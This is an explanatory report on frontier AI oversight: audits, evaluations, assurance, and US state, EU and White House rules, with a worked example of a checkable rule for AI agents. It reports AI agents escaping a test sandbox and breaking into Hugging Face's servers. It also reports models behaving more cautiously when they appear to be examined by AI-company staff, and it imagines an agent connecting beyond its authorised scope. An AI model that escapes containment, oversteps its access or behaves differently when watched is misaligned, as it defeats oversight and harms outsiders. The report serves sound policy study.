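# How oversight of advanced AI is put into practice in government and industry

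## What oversight of advanced AI means and who carries it out

Oversight of advanced AI means checking whether the companies that build the most capable AI models keep them safe, and making those companies act when a check finds a fault. It also covers public bodies that use these models. Specialists call the companies that build them frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, which can write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without someone directing each step. A model that carries out tasks this way is called an agent.

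*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of advanced AI into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack; behaviour that neither developer nor user intended; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms from people's interactions with the systems, such as emotional dependence. An organisation's oversight framework is all the rules, roles, checks and consequences that apply to its AI work. Much of the vocabulary comes from accountancy and product testing, and writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably, so it helps to follow one example.

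### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model refuses requests for help with biological weapons.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. To test safeguards, evaluators might send the model many requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen, some direct and some posing as a vaccine researcher's questions, and count the refusals. The count doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals. A model that often fails to refuse but knows little about pathogens may be less of a worry than one that nearly always refuses but knows a great deal. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must test for dangerous capabilities before they add safety measures, and test again afterwards to see whether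 the measures work. High scores on capability tests are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models have quickly reached the top of publicly described tests, including some meant to measure practical laboratory skill, but that such tests still miss much of what real laboratory work involves.

An audit checks an organisation or system against stated criteria and reports a finding. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety framework, a document stating which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. If the framework commits the company to testing the refusal safeguard before every release, an auditor would ask whether staff tested the version that customers now use, whether anyone left out bad results, and who approved the release. The auditor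 might also repeat some of the tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats evaluations as the procedures that underlie an audit, and says the audit's value depends on how rigorous they are and whether they inform decisions. If a company follows a weak testing plan exactly, an auditor who checks only against that plan will find nothing wrong.

Certification is a formal statement by a qualified body that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. One standard already in use for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, concerns management. A certifier would look for a procedure that covers risks such as weapons misuse, people responsible for it, and records showing that they follow it. The certificate would not directly show how the model answers a question on anthrax. Certifiers also need to be checked, and this is done through accreditation. After September 2025, UKAS, Britain's national accreditation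 service, was still developing its scheme for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The UK government also considered certifying the methods that assessors use, but decided that the market was not ready (*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, 2025). Officials reasoned that good practice is still taking shape, so a certificate might imply agreement where none exists, and that a fixed certificate makes methods harder to update.

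Assurance gives people who cannot check a claim themselves justified confidence that it is true. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance work as measuring, evaluating and communicating. A hospital manager or an insurer deciding whether to believe the refusal claim cannot run the tests or read the company's records. They can use a report by someone who did, provided it identifies who did the work, which version of the model they examined, what access they had and what they left out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system when an assessment leaves out major risks. Her firm sells assurance, which gives her an interest in stricter rules, but her point is still valid.

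### The actors and their powers

| Actor | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own teams | Models with and without safeguards, training records, incident logs | Only what management has authorised them to stop or change |
| Board | What managers and assessors report to it | Changes to policy, staffing and release plans |
| Outside assessors | What the developer agrees to show them | Nothing; they can publish within their contract, or walk away |
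| Government testing institutes | By agreement, models before release and sometimes internal documents | Usually nothing |
| Regulators | Records that the law entitles them to demand | Reports, corrections and penalties, within that law |
| Customers, insurers and investors | Public documents, and whatever they can bargain for | Contract terms, on pain of taking their money elsewhere |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring or must hand over | Changes of conduct, penalties, repayment of profits |

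Of those who oversee advanced AI, the developer's own staff see the most. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual procedure at the large developers that belong to the Forum. Staff first test whether a model's capabilities cross a threshold of danger. If they do, the developer adds safeguards, then judges how well these work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But staff are not independent of the result, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. Directors can overrule a decision to launch, but they depend heavily on the information managers give them. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, therefore provides for a board committee to oversee findings and the company's response.

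Outside assessors are independent of the developer and often have specialist knowledge. They include research organisations such as METR, which measures how far models can act on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. However, these assessors have limited bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release but got four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to the voluntary standard against which SecureBio reported this.

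An assessor cannot make a company fix the problems it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. It could trace a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 25 of them. The paper counted only public responses that credited the finding, so companies may have quietly fixed more problems, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

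The main government testing institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also gain access largely by agreement. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that both found safety problems in models before release and that developers then dealt with them.

Regulators and courts are the first overseers in the table with legal force. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to take away profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it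 out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the suit began. A judge can order more than anybody else in the table, but only after somebody brings a case, which often means after harm has occurred.

*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports Miles Brundage's view that large buyers, insurers and investors could make audits a condition of doing business with AI developers. In January 2026, they mostly had to rely on what the developers told them.

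### Why published documents are not enough

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, its risks and the tests behind the claims. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three of the most detailed such reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details about the chemical and biological tests that the other two lacked, so readers could not compare the three companies' results with much confidence.

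AI developers are right to withhold some information. The evidence that would settle the refusal claim includes the exact requests that got through and the model's answers, which nobody should publish. A full description of a safeguard would help people defeat it, and competitors could use details of training methods. Epoch AI accepts that caution about hazardous information may explain part of the secrecy around biological tests, but doubts that it explains all of it.

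Outsiders have reason to doubt a company's disclosures because the company decides what to leave out and gains from a favourable result and an early launch. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator had gradually handed more of its checking to manufacturers. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. The arrangement put even honest specialists in a bad position. Outsiders need someone without a stake in the outcome who can examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion about it.

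### Why financial audit is only a partial model

Financial auditors already do work close to that of AI assessors. They read highly sensitive records, keep most of what they learn confidential, and publish an opinion that outsiders rely on. AI assessors can borrow auditors' rules on conflicts of interest and their distinction between error and fraud, but auditing procedures are harder to transfer.

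Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of advanced AI involves. Accountants, by contrast, work from rules that their profession has settled over decades. The tests for AI are also in dispute. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems properly, and that results become less accurate as the systems become more complex.

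Unlike a company's accounts for last year, an AI model can also change while auditors are examining it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes evaluations of three OpenAI models released within eleven months, and developers also adjust models and the surrounding software between releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. They want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit can support.

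Unlike a ledger, an AI model may respond differently depending on who seems to be examining it. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. The reasoning of newer models no longer shows this, so an assessor may not notice the change in behaviour.

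Financial auditing also has a patchy record. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a reason to keep Enron happy, and it was partly checking work it had helped to design.

### From voluntary pledges to public demand

Most of today's arrangements began as promises. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test their systems before release. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, governments recommended safety testing, evaluations and transparency measures to the companies, and the UK government set up the first state-backed institute for advanced AI safety. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December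 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Nobody outside the companies could enforce these pledges. "They kind of write their own rules," Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, told Kahn. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and that their assessments were one-off. By then, lawmakers had begun to make parts of the pledges legally binding, first in the European Union and, from 2026, in California. But in autumn 2026, no law in force required developers to give outside evaluators access.

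The politics of AI oversight changed in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of internal risk teams, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Six days later more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to accept evaluators that no developer owns and whose pay does not depend on their findings.

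On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. Depending on the task, they would receive unfinished models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics soon compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

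## Working out which laws and commitments apply

The law now requires much of OpenAI's safety work, though no law required it to admit outside assessors under its November programme. A smaller rival has different duties, and so does a hospital that buys software built on OpenAI's models. To work out its duties, an organisation has to establish its role in making or using AI, the size of the model and the company, where people use the product, and when each rule takes effect.

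### Role, size, place and date

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover developers, the companies that train models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. For example, a hospital is a deployer if it buys software to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. Once the relevant rules take effect, the hospital will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the software and keep its logs. If the hospital substantially modifies the software or puts its own name on it, it becomes the provider and takes on a provider's heavier duties.

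Lawmakers measure a model's size by the number of calculations, or operations, that computers perform to train it. All three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's strictest rules for models start at 10²⁵, a tenth of that. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore subject to those EU rules but to none of the three state laws. Illinois also counts any later fine-tuning or other material modification towards the total. Its wording leaves it unclear whether the law covers a company that lightly retrains another firm's very large model, since the original training may count towards that company's total.

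The states impose extra duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can count as large.

A company can have legal duties in a place where it has no office. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. In Illinois, making a model available to customers counts as deploying it.

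| Regime | Who has duties | What they must write | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; report with each new model | No outside auditor; the attorney general can sue | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Safety framework; model reports; registration details | No outside auditor; the attorney general can sue | From 1 January 2027 |
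| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same developers | The same kinds of document, plus a summary of each audit | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Providers of these models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation; copyright policy; summary of training data | The European Commission | Since 2 August 2025 |
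| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses or in regulated products | Technical documentation; declaration of conformity | The provider itself or a notified body | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Safety policies, in no set format | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Since 29 September 2026 |

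### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require frontier developers to undergo independent audits. The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays only the safety framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028. The other duties start on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley describes the timetable differently, giving 1 January 2028 as the start date for the whole law.

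The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition leaves out many of the harms that worry the public, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

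From January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with Illinois's emergency management agency to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and three contacts for officials. The company must also pay a share of the agency's costs. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day.

All frontier developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model that covers basics such as its intended uses and any restrictions. A system card that contains this information is enough. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report to the agency, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally. Other provisions require developers to report serious incidents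 and protect safety staff who raise concerns.

The two largest duties begin in January 2028. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards it applies, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Another of the ten is the use of outside parties to assess risks. Cooley reads this as a duty to use them, but the Act only requires the company to describe its approach.

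Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The rules for the auditor are fairly short:

- Competence. The auditor needs demonstrated ability to do the work, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
- Independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.
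- Access. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Some of these rules may be hard to apply. Auditors of advanced AI still have no generally accepted standards to follow. The Act also does not define "financial interest". The Act would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it might not exclude one that had a large consulting contract with the developer, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

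The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it has removed as far as those concerns allow. The Act entitles the authorities only to a redacted version, even when they ask for the report.

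A developer that skips the audit, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the company may worry more about a critical audit report than about the fine.

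### What the Illinois audit tests

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that contains the framework and reporting duties. Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor spends much of the audit checking whether the developer has kept its own promises.

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests in a specified test. The auditor can check the company's records to see whether the safeguards reached 99% before the release. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether 99% is high enough, whether the test is realistic, or whether the model is safe.

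Limiting the audit in this way makes sense because the methods for testing AI are still in dispute, so an auditor has no agreed measure of safety to apply. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, raised this problem at a Washington event, arguing that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. Illinois avoided writing technical limits that could soon go out of date, and gave auditors a question they can answer from records and interviews. The question is also useful, because an outsider who compares the company's records with its promises has a fair chance of noticing if staff cut tests short to meet a launch date.

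The main objection is that a company can write a framework that is easy to comply with. The law gives it a reason to do so, because the attorney general can fine a company for breaking a strict commitment but not for making a weak one. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which is another reason to promise little. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

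The Act limits this somewhat. A framework has to cover all ten subjects, and because it is public, researchers and rivals can criticise weak promises. The auditor's assessment of internal controls may also reveal problems that the framework does not mention. But none of this sets a minimum level of safety. Compliance was probably the only thing auditors could judge consistently under a first law, so readers of a favourable report also need to read the framework to know what the company had promised.

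### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53 came first. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and information about their models, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes.

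California requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can lawfully report that none did. The state relies on incident reports, investigations and employees who come forward to catch false statements. SB 53 protects those employees. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the bodies that assess AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like Illinois, New York will require large developers to register, name responsible contacts and help pay for the system, so a developer can prepare most of its paperwork for all three states together.

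The states also differ on which federal rules they would accept as a substitute for some of their own. Each lets a developer meet some state duties by following equivalent federal ones, but Morrison Foerster notes that only Illinois requires those federal rules to include independent audits.

### The European Union

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is trained software that can do many tasks, and a system is a product someone builds with it, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

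Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers since August 2026.

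The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the Code has a recognised way to show compliance, and one that does not must show it by other means. The Code has three chapters:

- Transparency contains a standard form for documenting a model.
- Copyright covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions not to collect their content.
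- Safety and Security applies only to models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments run from writing a safety framework to reporting incidents, and Commitment 8 concerns who in the company is responsible for each risk. Before release, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and how it has dealt with them.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. In summer 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both companies kept all their duties under the AI Act.

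The safety chapter also expects independent outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. An evaluator working under the Code examines what the model can do, while an Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its own rules, so a company cannot assume that one review will satisfy both requirements.

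Systems that the Act classes as high-risk have separate rules. Some are used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

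For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself, without outside approval. It compares its quality management system and technical documents with the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. Some systems that identify or categorise people by their faces or other physical characteristics must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Their providers can often avoid this by fully applying official European standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body. A CE mark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone outside the company has tested the AI.

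The EU has postponed these rules because the standards that would explain them were late. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start date for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

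### The White House Accord

The US has no federal counterpart to these laws. It does have the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of control:

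1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

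The arrangement is sensible, and it goes further than Illinois by requiring a board committee to see that the company fixes the faults. But the accord leaves most of the detail to the companies. It appoints no common auditor and sets no single test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, "auditor or evaluator" could mean a firm that reads records or a laboratory that attacks the model, which would produce very different evidence. The accord also has the same weakness as the Illinois audit, because an assessor who checks whether controls work "as intended" must start from what the company intended.

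Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. It also covers only the companies that signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The 60 days ended on 28 November, and there was no sign of a published proposal by early December. In late November Trump wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. He did not say who would have to use it, according to IBTimes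 UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

The missing definition changes very little for a developer working out its duties, because only Congress can alter the definition in federal law, and the state laws and the AI Act have their own definitions. A report from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, may matter more. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) states that the group has 120 days to describe the technology's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due in early February 2027.

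### Federal bills and the future of state law

Congress has considered turning similar ideas into law. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The auditors would have been private bodies called independent verification organisations, overseen by the Commerce Department, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

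The draft led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced on 23 July. It keeps independent audits and incident reporting. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The bill's effect on state law is its most disputed part. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether Illinois's audit duty, enacted in 2026 but starting in 2028, would count as new. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries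 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under that version, Illinois could probably keep any part of its audit duty that went further than the federal rules.

Industry groups prefer one national standard. At the Washington event, Schruers argued that conflicting state rules hurt smaller businesses most, and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states must be able to respond to new risks. The three frontier laws are similar enough that the cost of following all three is probably modest so far, but the industry's argument would be stronger if more states wrote their own audit rules.

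Obernolte hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But the Democrats had won both chambers in November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). None of the speakers Keith heard on 1 December was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

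The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of these measures is a statute. Unless a court or Congress decides otherwise, developers should plan to comply with the state laws.

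### A worked example

A hypothetical developer earned $600 million in 2025 and again in 2026. It trained its main model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in Illinois, California and the EU. It did not sign the White House Accord.

In December 2026, California already treats the company as a large developer, so it must have a published safety framework and a report for each new model. In the EU, it is the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so it must have notified the Commission, prepared its documentation and training-data summary, and tested the model for serious risks. It can sign the Code of Practice or show compliance in another way. The accord places no duties on the company, though a large customer could ask for the same four layers in a contract.

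The Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027. The company must have its disclosure statement on file and be ready to report incidents. If it releases a new model in March, it can probably publish one system card for both states, after checking the card against each law's list.

The EU's high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses on 2 December 2027. They matter to this company only if it sells a system for such a use. If it sells a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, it must complete a conformity assessment, which it can do itself. If another company builds the tool on this company's model and sells it, the other company is the tool's provider, but it will need information about the model from this company.

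From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the framework and the annual audit if the company's 2027 revenue was also above $500 million. The company can adapt its California framework, but it should first check that its staff can prove they follow every promise in it. The Act requires the company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later. If the company hires no auditor, its first penalty could be up to $1 million, about 0.17% of its revenue.

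Small changes in the facts would change the company's duties considerably. If revenue fell to $450 million in 2027, the company would no longer need an Illinois audit in 2028, but would still have to publish basic model reports and report incidents. If it had trained the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the frontier laws of California and Illinois would not apply, but its EU duties would stay the same. If people in New York can use the model, the company also needs to check whether the RAISE Act applies, even if it has never sought customers there.

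## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

An Illinois auditor will have to decide whether a developer has kept the commitments in its own framework. This is possible only if the auditor can tell when a commitment has been broken. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that several laboratories publish commitments that nobody can meaningfully audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company would keep that commitment even if it consulted no one.

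### From principle to decision

A rule that an assessor can check has nine parts.

1. The principle is a general aim, such as "our agents should be safe". Without one, staff can follow a rule for years after it has stopped serving any purpose.
2. The risk is the particular way in which things could go wrong. If nobody names it, staff tend to write rules about whatever they already measure.
3. The requirement describes what must be the case, in words that are either true or false on a given day. Without it, two honest people can look at the same facts and disagree about whether the company complied.
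4. The control is the measure that makes the requirement true, such as a technical block or an approval step. Otherwise compliance depends on everyone remembering the rule.
5. The owner is a named person who answers for the control and has the authority to repair it. When a control has no owner, each team can assume that another team is looking after it.
6. The evidence is the record that the control leaves behind. Without records, an assessor has only the staff's word.
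7. The test is a set procedure for examining the evidence or attacking the control, at a set frequency. Logs that nobody reads protect nobody.
8. The pass mark separates success from failure, and the company must fix it before the test. Otherwise people who want to launch a product can look at a poor result and decide that it is good enough.
9. The decision is what happens after a failure, and who can order it. If the company hasn't settled this, a failed test may lead only to a meeting.

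Anthropic's original safety framework required it to test its models at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Because the rule set a specific interval, the company could see that it had broken the rule and had to admit it. But the same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, a fault that could matter more than a three-day delay and that no deadline would have revealed.

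Companies may therefore choose pass marks that are easy to check but provide little evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, and to protect these against gaming, instead of only confirming results on tests the company picked.

### An illustrative rule for AI agents

The table shows two versions of a rule for a company that runs agents in cybersecurity tests, one vague and one that can be checked. Both are based on the principle that agents must stay within the scope they were authorised for. The example is invented and its numbers are illustrative.

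| Part | Version an assessor can check | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Agents must stay within the scope they were authorised for | The same |
| Risk | An agent in a test breaks into an outsider's computers | Agents may behave unexpectedly |
| Requirement | An agent may use only the accounts, files and network addresses on a list that a manager approves before the run | Agents operate within appropriate boundaries |
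| Control | A filter blocks all other addresses; the agent's passwords expire when the run ends | Suitable safeguards |
| Owner | The head of agent infrastructure, by name | Relevant teams |
| Evidence | A log of every action and connection, including blocked attempts, stored where agents cannot alter it | Monitoring |
| Test | Software compares every connection with the list; staff read a random 5% of runs; a tester attacks the filter each month | Periodic reviews |
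| Pass mark | No completed connections outside the list; at most 20 blocked attempts per 10,000 runs | Risk remains acceptable |
| Decision | After one completed connection, the duty engineer, named on a rota, stops the run without asking anyone; the head of security decides when it may restart | Proportionate action where concerns arise |

Suppose an agent connects to another company's server at two in the morning and stays connected for 40 minutes. Under the first version, one log entry is enough to prove a breach. If the duty engineer saw the alert and let the run continue, that is a second breach, which can be traced to the engineer.

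Under the vague version, the company can answer every criticism. It can say that the boundaries were appropriate to the risks it knew about, that it was monitoring the agent because a log existed, and that a review the following month was proportionate because the agent did no damage. An assessor might find this unconvincing, but could not point to a sentence the company had broken, even if the facts were worse.

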